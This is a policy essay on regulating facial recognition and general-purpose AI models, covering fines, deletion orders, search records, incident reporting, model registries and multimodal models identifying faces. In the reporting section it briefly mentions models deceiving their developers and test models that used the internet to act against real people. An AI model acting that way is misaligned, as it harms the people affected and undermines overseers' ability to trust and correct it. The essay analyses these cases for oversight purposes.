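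Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The company denied that its technology monitors behaviour and argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). More than four years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about whether the regulator had the power to impose it, and nobody had yet ruled on whether it was justified.

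### Why the sales limits lasted

The most obvious reason is that Clearview is an American company. If it breaks the 2022 order, the ACLU can ask the Illinois court to punish it, while a Greek regulator has no comparable option.

The American order also required less of Clearview than the European orders did. Clearview had already given up its private customers, while deleting every European face would have damaged the product it sells to police. The American sales limits might not have lasted if they had also covered police departments.

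Sales are also easier to check than deletions. A private customer needs an account, and an employee may tell a reporter about it. Nobody outside Clearview can easily find out whether a particular Greek citizen's face is still in the database.

European regulators may have had more success against Clearview's customers than against Clearview itself, because they can collect a fine from a police force in their own country. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the software, and the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could face heavy penalties. By 2024 Clearview said it had no customers in the EU, though it may have left for other reasons.

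Some Europeans now want to hold the company's managers responsible. The Dutch regulator has investigated whether directors are personally liable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to arrest if they travel to Europe. The risk of arrest might be a stronger threat than another unpaid fine, but it depends on prosecutors taking up the case.

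### Everalbum and Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to destroy what it built with improperly obtained data. Its first such order involving face recognition was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, the company told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum used faces from users' photographs to train software that it sold to other businesses. It also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts.

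The complaint contains further evidence that biometric laws work. In 2018, the app began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the EU whether they wanted face recognition, but it didn't ask anyone else until 2019.

Everalbum had to delete photographs from closed accounts, face templates made without consent and any algorithms developed with users' photographs. The company still sold face recognition afterwards. It had already closed its Ever app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its latest algorithm, released in 2020, used no data from Ever. The order took away the benefit of the misused data but left the company with its staff, its methods and enough other photographs to train a replacement.

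In December 2023, the FTC took action against a deployer of face recognition, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Acting on false matches, staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC barred Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

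But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, after a Reuters investigation, so the order only prevented it from starting again. The company went bankrupt and closed its last shops in 2025, three years before the ban was due to end. The order may have mattered more as a warning to other retailers. Checking this would require counting the American shops that used face recognition before and after the order, but shops don't generally have to register their systems.

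### Bunnings wins the right to scan

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used face recognition in 62 shops between 2018 and 2021. The system compared everyone who came in with a database of people the company considered high-risk. In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled that this broke the Privacy Act.

A tribunal overturned the most important part of that ruling in early 2026. It accepted that Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders, in very large shops that sell axes and drills that people could use as weapons. The company could therefore scan customers without their consent for the limited purpose of preventing such crimes. The tribunal also took into account that the system kept little data and protected it well.

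Bunnings still lost on other points. It hadn't properly told customers about the scanning, and it had no formal, documented risk assessment, according to National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026). The tribunal also left in place the finding that the Act applies even when a system keeps facial data for only milliseconds. The Commissioner didn't appeal. Her office, the OAIC, said in a statement that retailers should treat the decision as a case study rather than as permission to use facial recognition.

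Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, fears that the decision will spread the technology through shops and other private spaces. The spread of live facial recognition among British police after the *Bridges* judgment supports that fear. A greeting card chain might try to show that it needs to scan everyone, though it would have more trouble doing so than Bunnings.

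### Books are easier to count than harms

Fixed damages work when someone can count the violations and identify the victims. The face templates in a company's database make both possible. Developers of general-purpose models also have some victims who can be counted and identified, most obviously the authors whose books they copied.

American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a permanent library of millions of pirated ones. In September the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial, because statutory damages for that many works range from about $360 million to $72 billion.

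The settlement resembles Facebook's. Anthropic paid a large sum and agreed to destroy the pirated files, and its models stayed on sale. The payment was for how it obtained the books, so it gives developers a reason to buy or license their data but doesn't make the resulting models safer. Anthropic could afford it, as it announced that same month that it had raised $13 billion from investors. A small developer with the same files might have had to settle as Clearview did, by offering a share of the company.

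Music companies have used lawsuits to change AI products. Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later. Both deals provided for licensed services in 2026, and Suno said it would retire its existing models once licensed ones were available. These settlements go further than Anthropic's because the plaintiffs used their claims about old recordings to influence how the companies would train and sell later models.

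Copyright is much narrower than the Illinois Act. It protects a novelist whose book is in the training data, but someone whose medical history a model learned from a web forum may have no registered work to sue over. A legislature could entitle that person to a fixed sum, but they would first have to find out that their post was in the data. Clearview can look up a face in its database, whereas a developer can search its stored training data for a name but can't find everything the finished model learned about one person.

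### Deleting a very large model

Like a ban, an order to delete a model takes away its harmless uses, even if the unlawful data was a tiny part of its training. For example, a 100,000-word book would be one part in 100 million of a training set of 10 trillion words.

Everalbum could replace its algorithm because face recognition models are small and the company had other photographs, but retraining a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers are developing ways to make a finished model "unlearn" particular data, but it is hard to show that the information is gone. A model that no longer repeats a passage when prompted directly may still repeat it when prompted differently.

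Courts also disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights didn't store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The Munich court's approach will make it easier for plaintiffs to justify deleting a model.

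A deletion order, like a ban, can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a court would have to act before the model is released.

For most large models, a deadline makes more sense than immediate deletion. A court could let the developer keep the current model for a year if it removed the unlawful data before training the next one. Developers replace their models often, so this would cost them much less than starting again at once. The order would have to cover text written by the old model, because a developer might train the new model on that text and so pass on some of what the old one had learned. Immediate deletion makes sense for a small model built mainly from stolen data, or for one whose main purpose is unlawful.

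### When nobody can say what caused the harm

Many of the worst harms from general-purpose models would be hard to trace to a particular mistake. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people with some illness suffer a serious complication, and a chatbot's bad advice raises this to 15. The chatbot has harmed about 5 people in every 1,000, but nobody can tell which of the 15 they are. For any one of the 15, the chance that the advice caused the complication is 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%.

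Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. By that standard, all fifteen claimants would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the five injuries it caused. If a court instead made the developer pay a third of each person's losses, the total would roughly match the losses it caused, but ten people would receive money for harm that the chatbot didn't cause.

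Conversation logs can help show whether a chatbot caused harm, but they don't prove it. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in 2024, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. A judge let most of her claims proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death. A victim of fraud has even less evidence, because they probably can't find out which model, if any, wrote the message that fooled them.

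The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, address part of this problem. They treat software as a product. If technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm once the claimant shows that it likely did. That would help someone who knows which product to blame, but it might not help the fifteen patients, because their difficulty is statistical.

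The Illinois Act avoids the need to prove causation by penalising a step that the company controls. Legislators could do the same for general-purpose models by setting fixed penalties for skipping a safety test, failing to report an incident or training on private conversations without consent. Only the last has identifiable victims who could sue. For the others, a public official would have to bring the case, as in Texas. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. By comparison, an employer that scanned 100,000 Illinois workers without consent could owe $100 million.

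Penalties only work against a developer that a court can reach. The big American developers have offices and paying customers in Europe, so they can't ignore a European fine the way Clearview did. But a company that releases open weights and has no European assets could ignore one. European regulators would then have to pursue the businesses that use its model, as the Dutch regulator threatened to do with Clearview's customers.

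## Records, incident reports and inspection

A regulator can't punish a police force for a facial recognition search it never hears about. Bans, purchasing rules and limits on which offences police can use the technology to investigate all depend on a record that somebody outside the force can check.

### What a search record needs

Suppose a detective searches for a burglar's face, the software returns 50 candidates, and police arrest one of them. To find out later whether everyone followed the rules, an inspector would need these entries:

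| Entry | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the search and who ran it | Whether the user was trained, and whether another agency ran a search that a local ban forbids |
| The offence and case number | Whether police kept to the permitted offences |
| The original picture and any edits | Whether the face was clear enough to search |
| Software version, threshold and gallery | Whether police used the settings that someone had tested |
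| Every candidate returned, or none | How often the software proposes strangers |
| What police did next, and on what other evidence | Whether a match alone led to an arrest |

The record has to include searches that found nobody. A police department that logs ten successful searches and leaves out ninety unsuccessful ones will appear to have perfect software. When the supplier runs the software on its own servers, its records provide a second count of searches. If the supplier counts 1,000 searches and the department counts 900, someone has to explain the missing 100.

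### London's public log

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists live deployments in London from 6 January to 16 October. Each row gives the place, date, watchlist size, threshold, alerts, arrests and an estimate of the faces scanned. The rows add up to about 295 deployments, 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, which is about 1 in 270,000 faces or 0.6% of alerts. This is far lower than the National Physical Laboratory's estimate for a threshold of 0.60, probably in part because the force used 0.64 in every deployment.

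The log also shows how fast use is growing. The force made 203 deployments, about four a week, in the year to September 2025, according to Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. In 2026 it has averaged about seven a week.

Some rows of the log contain mistakes. The King's Cross row for 16 May records three alerts and three arrests but doesn't classify any of the alerts as true or false. The Uxbridge row for 1 October gives a false alert rate 100 times too low. These mistakes matter little, and outsiders can find them only because the force publishes every row.

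The log's omissions are more serious. In Tooting on 26 March, the cameras produced 15 correct alerts, and police took no action on 12 of them. The log omits the reasons for this, what any of the 15 people were wanted for, and their ethnicity. The force's 2025 annual report did include ethnicity, and eight of that year's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant.

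Whether that's right depends on the racial makeup of the watchlist and of the crowds that walked past. If half the crowd was Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If the crowd matched London's population, which is 13.5% Black, that would happen less than once in 100,000 times. The real crowds were probably somewhere in between. The force could settle the question by publishing estimates for both the crowds and the watchlist.

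Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is similar but leaves out the threshold, so readers can't properly compare its results with London's. Neither log covers retrospective searches, which British police run about 25,000 times a month on the national database alone.

### American arrest reports

Many American police departments disclose much less. In 2024 the *Washington Post* obtained records from departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations that used facial recognition. Police routinely failed to tell the people they arrested that they had used the software, according to beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*. Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds* reports that officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect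 "through investigative means", or credited a witness. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention the software in written reports.

Without proper records, nobody can know how many wrongful arrests there have been. In 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least eight, the Federation of American Scientists at least nine, and the privacy group EPIC fourteen. These counts include only publicised cases.

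### The British audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited five police forces' use of facial recognition in 2025 and 2026. It began with South Wales and Gwent. In August 2025 it reported "a high level of assurance" about their procedures for live and retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. The ICO had agreed the scope with the forces beforehand. It published the number of recommendations at each priority level but not their details, Computer Weekly reported.

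The ICO audited Leicestershire and Essex next. It rated Essex's controls on retrospective searches as high and its controls on live ones as reasonable, according to Biometric Update. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) acknowledges that Essex had paused live deployments over possible bias before the audit. The force's list of deployments ends in August 2025, and the auditors came in November.

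The ICO published its overall findings on 18 August 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* (2026), it made 107 recommendations, about 21 per force, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The forces needed clearer senior responsibility, better training and more checks for bias. Some also lacked clear records of where their images came from and who received them. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that compliance was better for live searches than for retrospective ones, which police use far more widely.

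A force that accepts a recommendation has only promised to carry it out. To judge whether the audits changed anything, the public would need to know how many of the 107 recommendations the forces had carried out a year later, and whether forces that the ICO didn't audit had improved as much.

The audits also depended on what police and officials chose to mention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave South Wales and Gwent its favourable report in August 2025, when police chiefs had known for about eleven months that the national database's software was biased. The ICO complained that it did not find out until that November, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". An auditor who checks whether a force follows its procedures can miss a fault in software that somebody else runs. The watchdog the British government has promised should therefore be able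 to demand test results from the Home Office and suppliers as well as from police.

### Who found the violations

Most of the known violations and undisclosed uses of facial recognition came to light through people outside the department responsible:

- Journalists found Austin's borrowed searches, Clearview's free trials, Project NOLA's alerts to New Orleans police and the immigration app Mobile Fortify.
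- Campaigners and residents used records requests to show that New Orleans police were sending photographs to outsiders.
- Arrested people and their lawyers exposed false matches, as Robert Williams did in Detroit.
- Official auditors found the 1,000 searches that a federal agency hadn't known about, and British inspectors found investigators who relied too heavily on a match.

San Francisco's list of forbidden requests is the main exception. Self-reporting seems to work when someone else can check the report and the law specifies exactly what goes in it, as San Francisco's did. It works badly when the department decides what counts as a use of facial recognition, as in New Orleans.

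This list can't show what share of violations each route catches, because journalists publish what they find and internal investigators may not. Journalists also find more where public records laws are strong, so a place with no reported scandals may just have weaker laws.

### Telling the accused

A defendant has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a face search, but first has to know that the search took place. In one of the clearest American rulings on this, the New Jersey Appellate Division in 2023 ordered prosecutors to hand over 13 kinds of information about the facial recognition search that had helped police identify the defendant, Francisco Arteaga.

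The New Jersey Supreme Court returned to the question in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had shown security footage to a confidential informant, who knew two of the people in it by nickname. Police also used facial recognition, and prosecutors charged Miles with murder. A trial judge ordered disclosure of the same 13 items, according to Appellate Law NJ's *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026).

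On 24 June the Supreme Court unanimously upheld part of that order. Prosecutors must identify the tools and materials that investigators used and explain how they used them. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports that the judges rejected a "rigid checklist" but said this basic information would be the minimum in most cases. They excluded the software's source code from the required disclosure, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*. This compromise is reasonable because the original picture and the other candidates are usually more useful to a defence lawyer than the code.

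Other courts have been less helpful to defendants. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes the case of Willie Lynch in Florida. Police didn't tell him that software had picked him out as a drug dealer, or that it had given the match only one star for confidence. In 2018 an appeals court refused him a new trial because he hadn't shown that the missing evidence would probably have changed the result, which is hard to show without seeing it. In 2025 a Michigan court called another defendant's request too speculative. In New York, prosecutors cited trade secrets when a man accused of stealing socks asked about the search that had identified him.

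Washington State's 2020 law and a later one in Colorado require agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition. Maryland's 2024 law also requires disclosure of the system's name and the databases searched. Lesley recommends copying an Idaho law that stops anyone from using trade secrets to block disclosure about software that scores defendants' risk before trial.

Prosecutors can disclose only what police tell them, and one department admitted to the *Post* that its officers may not always have told prosecutors. Many defendants plead guilty before trial. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police wrongly arrested after a false match, considered pleading guilty. Disclosure therefore needs to come with the charge, or at least before any plea. Even then, it won't reach people whom police searched for or questioned but never charged.

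### What developers must report

The new rules on frontier models rely heavily on self-reporting. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines shown in the table. The New York column covers the RAISE Act as amended in 2026, which takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
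|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases such a risk | Largely the same as California |
| Deadline for first report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
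| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident. So if a chatbot's medical advice contributed to one patient's death, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it in California, but would have ten days to report it under the EU Code. If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the EU Code would require a report within five days, while California would require one only after a death or injury, when it might be too late to do much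 about the theft.

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that takes two months to decide can still meet New York's 72-hour limit. That gives it a reason to investigate slowly, much as British police had little reason to look for false matches.

Reporting rules can also leave out near misses. When models under test at the AI Security Institute used the internet to act against real people, the institute disclosed it voluntarily. California's law probably wouldn't have required a report unless someone had been injured or the models had deceived their developer. Airlines and pilots report near misses because the same fault may kill people the next time, and that reason applies at least as strongly to a model that millions of people use.

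There is little evidence yet on whether any of this works. California keeps incident reports out of its public records system and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. No regulator appears to have penalised a developer for a missing report. The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a different duty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said the framework didn't require them in that case. The group relied on comparing documents OpenAI had published, so outsiders are already doing some of the checking here too.

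California must also let members of the public report incidents. The history of facial recognition suggests that these reports, if someone reads them, could matter as much as the developers' own.

### What a developer can see

Many face recognition suppliers sell software that runs on a police force's own computers, so the suppliers may never see a search. Clearview is an exception, because its customers search a database that the company hosts. Data from the company allowed BuzzFeed News to list agencies whose managers hadn't known about their officers' searches.

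As with Clearview, each request to most leading general-purpose models passes through the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and either can keep a record. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed the accounts and warned those affected. No police oversight board has been able to monitor face searches across a whole country in a comparable way.

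But seeing a request doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user whose chats described gun violence, but decided the chats didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The cost to privacy

A log of chatbot requests can include people's illnesses, debts and affairs, whereas a log of police searches mostly records what officials do at work. A government that could read the chatbot log would learn far more from it than from street cameras. Ansari points out that monitoring each request intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't.

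Monitoring also produces false alarms, for the same reason that live cameras do. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million daily requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The filter would flag 900 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests that staff read would be harmless.

Defenders of central logging have some good replies. Developers already keep many conversations to run their services, so a rule could reduce the intrusion by limiting how long they keep them. Software can do the first check and delete whatever it doesn't flag. Researchers can study grouped summaries instead of individual chats, and a law can require police to get a warrant. A council can log its employees' work accounts in full without monitoring anyone's private account.

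A court or legislature can override these limits once the data exists. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised conversations. Short retention is the safest protection because nobody can demand a record that no longer exists, but an investigator who arrives six months after an incident may find nothing. A fair compromise would be to delete ordinary private chats within weeks and keep flagged chats and the logs of public bodies for longer.

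### When there is no central record

A user can run an open-weight model on a private computer and leave no record with the developer. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. But he concludes that this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state running its own model.

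A police force that runs a downloaded model can still log every request itself, and a law can require this whether or not the model is hosted. The drawback, as with the face search software police have long run on their own machines, is that the organisation under inspection keeps the record. A fraudster with a downloaded model won't keep a record. If fraudsters switch from hosted models to downloaded ones, the central log will show less misuse even though actual misuse hasn't fallen.

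### Registering models

With a registry, a government would at least know which models exist and who is responsible for them. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose that each country set one up for frontier models. Before releasing a model, its developer would submit details such as its size, training computation, data sources, test results and security, then confirm or update them twice a year. Registration wouldn't be a licence, but the government could fine developers that failed to register, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered.

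The proposal draws on rules in other industries. The EU makes companies register any chemical they produce or import in quantities above a tonne a year, and American regulators keep a registry of devices that contain radioactive material. Company registers also require a named agent who can accept legal papers. Such an agent would have helped the Greek regulator when nobody came to receive its decision against Clearview, although it wouldn't have made the company pay.

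Registering a model takes little work compared with testing or licensing it, and the developer already has most of the information. Deciding which models to include is harder. McKernon and colleagues wanted to set the threshold just above the models available in September 2024, but many ordinary models have probably passed it by now. Their proposal would let developers group related models into families, but a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may not know whether its version needs a new entry or a change to an existing one.

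A registry of models also doesn't record how people use them. It could show that a police force's chatbot runs on a registered model, but not that officers use it to summarise witness statements. The force would have to publish its own list of uses, as the Metropolitan Police do for live facial recognition.

McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be largely confidential, to protect trade secrets and security. Some details should stay secret, such as how a developer guards its weights. But journalists, campaigners and defence lawyers uncovered most of the known misuse of facial recognition, and they couldn't use a closed registry. The model's name, its developer, its release date and a summary of its tests could be public without helping a thief or a competitor much.

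## A worked case: general-purpose models that can recognise faces

Many general-purpose models now accept pictures as well as text, so a police officer can give one a photograph and ask who is in it. Some of these models can recognise faces even though their developers didn't build them to. Most facial recognition rules are written for software built for that purpose.

### How well they match faces

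*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open-weight models by showing them pairs of faces and asking whether both were the same person. Half of the 6,000 pairs in each dataset showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. It allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons and counted how many genuine matches each model found. The last row of the table comes from this second study, and the other rows come from the first.

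| Test | Measure | Best general model | Dedicated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ordinary web photographs | Accuracy | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP-FP, front view against profile | Accuracy | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| AgeDB-30, pictures 30 years apart | Accuracy | 68.5% | 98.3% |
| RFW, four ethnic groups | Accuracy | 69.5% | 98.4% |
| WebFace42M subset, 50,000 people | Genuine matches found | 50.2% | 99.3% |

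Nearly half of the 27 models averaged below 54%, which is close to guessing. Even 93.3% accuracy is poor for a search, because it means about 400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. If half of those were false matches, the model wrongly matched about 1 in 15 pairs of strangers. At that rate, searching for a face in a gallery of 1,000 strangers would produce about 67 false matches.

General models are also slow at searching databases. A dedicated algorithm only has to compare stored templates, whereas a general model has to process the searched picture alongside each picture in the database. If it could compare ten pairs a second, one search of the 19 million pictures in the UK's police database would take 22 days.

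Licence terms kept Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial models. Elobaid (2026) tested one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*. The model judged 90.0% of face pairs correctly, but its accuracy was 94.5% for white men and 80.1% for Asian women.

Other models do worst on different groups. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, found that five of eight models had their highest error rate for white people on one dataset. They also warn that a bad model can look fair because it is about equally bad for everyone.

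Sony and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o matters most for police. They chose 200 pairs of faces, half of which a dedicated algorithm called AdaFace had got wrong. GPT-4o was right every time when they asked neutrally whether the faces belonged to the same person. When they told it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain that verdict, it was right on only 116 pairs and corrected 16 of AdaFace's 100 mistakes. The perfect score may overstate GPT-4o's ability, since these are well-known web photographs that it could have seen in training. But a police force that wanted an assistant to check a match would have to withhold the algorithm's verdict from it, as it should with a second human examiner.

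An officer might also ask a general-purpose model to improve a picture before searching with a dedicated facial recognition system. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) tested this use by having ChatGPT and Gemini draw the hidden part of masked faces. At a threshold that allows one false match in a million, between 45% and 52% of the resulting faces failed to match the real person.

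None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may be considerably better.

### What developers forbid

In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its first widely available model that could read images, to decline requests to identify people. It tested the model on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, as stand-ins for private individuals, its own employees. OpenAI reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of the time.

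The current written policies differ a good deal:

- **Anthropic** has the plainest rule. Its developer guide, Anthropic's *Vision*, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so".
- **OpenAI** forbids face recognition databases made without people's consent and real-time biometric identification in public places. Since 20 November, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have also required its approval for any law enforcement use. The approval rule in OpenAI's 2025 policy named only national security and intelligence.
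- **Google** bars people from using biometrics without legally required consent and from tracking others without consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention naming someone in a photograph, and it allows exceptions where the public benefit is large.
- **Meta** forbids users of its open-weight Llama 4 models to infer private information about people, including their identity, without a legal right to do so (Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*). Government agencies can ask Meta for exceptions.

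Companies can also change these policies without outside approval. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reports that in 2026 Meta removed six bans from the global terms for its own assistant, including one on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement in public places. Meta may have kept the bans in its regional terms.

In June, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. It appeared designed to identify people the wearer looks at (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Meta said it was only exploring the idea and removed the code a day after the report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

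Enforcement is less visible than the policies themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

### How consistently models refuse

Since OpenAI reported its 98% figure, researchers have mostly measured how often models refuse related requests. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), Gemini refused 92% of requests to say which of two people was more likely to be gay, and GPT refused 91%. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models to describe people in photographs, and four almost never refused. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 65% of pictures of Asian people but 49% of pictures of Middle Eastern people, so if refusals protect privacy, it protected some ethnic groups more than others.

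A model can therefore score low on a face test because it is unable to do the task or because it refuses to. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's models did much worse on some face tasks when accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, apparently because the service declined to answer or blurred the faces.

A wrong name may be worse than a refusal. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked to identify the people in a picture where the actor Leonardo DiCaprio had been obscured. The model named a British politician and an American broadcaster, and gave different names when asked again. But once DiCaprio was suggested, it could give reasons why he might be in the picture. It could do the same for a detective who asks whether a picture shows a particular suspect.

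These refusals also mostly concern names and sensitive traits. Gemini didn't refuse any of Elobaid's requests to compare two faces.

### An officer asks who is in a photograph

Suppose a detective uploads a still of a shoplifter to a general-purpose AI assistant and asks who the person is. The assistant might refuse, or it might offer a name, which would probably be a guess if the person isn't famous. The rules that apply depend on where the detective works.

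San Francisco's ban binds the police department, and using a name that the assistant got from the face would probably break it. The city could still keep the assistant for other work, under the exception for products with built-in face recognition. The department could find out if the detective used a city account that logs requests, but perhaps only the developer would have a record if the detective used a personal phone.

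In the EU, the prohibition on live identification doesn't apply to a stored picture. The rule on recordings hasn't taken effect yet, and its exemption for identifying a possible suspect for the first time would probably cover this search. It is also unclear whether the assistant counts as a biometric identification system, because the AI Act defines biometric identification as a comparison with people's data in a database. A police gallery is a database, but a model that recognises a footballer from its training has only its weights, and courts in London and Munich have disagreed about whether weights contain the works a model learned from. Data protection law applies to the police either way, but a regulator would have to audit the force to learn of the request.

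Illinois's biometric law exempts the police, so any claim would be against the developer. The law doesn't cover ordinary photographs, so a court would have to decide whether the model had scanned the geometry of the face. Developers have reason to worry about the answer. Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024) state that the technology behind a feature that makes pictures of its users "is not facial recognition". But the feature's terms make users waive any claim against Meta under the Illinois law and promise that the photographs show nobody else. A detective can't waive a suspect's rights, but the suspect is unlikely to hear about the upload, and the law's exemption for government contractors might protect a developer working under a police contract.

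Oakland's purchasing ordinance requires the department to get a council vote before it uses a surveillance tool for a new purpose. If the city bought the assistant to write letters, identifying suspects is clearly a new purpose. But nobody bought it as a surveillance tool, so staff may not realise that the ordinance could apply, and whoever reads the account logs would have to notice the new use.

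Virginia's rule works best here. It requires a NIST score, which excludes any assistant that NIST hasn't tested. The general models in Sony and colleagues' study would probably not have reached the 98% minimum. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the best of them found 82% of genuine matches, even on the easy LFW photographs. That is also below the 95% recommended in the NIST and industry guidelines that *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, uses as a benchmark.

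A general model that passed would still be a problem for the Virginia rule, because its accuracy score would hold only for the question used in the test. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same 200 pairs ranged from 58% to 100%, depending on the question. Some models also can't produce usable similarity scores. One of the nine that Öztürk and colleagues tested gave only two different scores, so nobody could set a sensible match threshold for it.

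### Identifying someone without comparing faces

Now suppose the shoplifter is wearing a football shirt with a local club's badge and the number 9. The assistant recognises the badge, works out the town from a street sign, finds the club's team list online and gives the detective the name of the player who wears number 9, without comparing any faces. The name may be wrong, since the shoplifter could have borrowed the shirt.

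*MultiPriv* (2025) tests whether models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, can link clues like these to a particular person. It treats this linking as a privacy risk in its own right, one that most facial recognition rules don't cover.

| Rule | Does it still apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | Probably not | It names face recognition |
| EU rule on searching recordings | Probably not | A shirt isn't biometric data |
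| Illinois biometric law | No | Nobody scanned a face |
| Virginia's minimum score | No | There is no face match for NIST to score |
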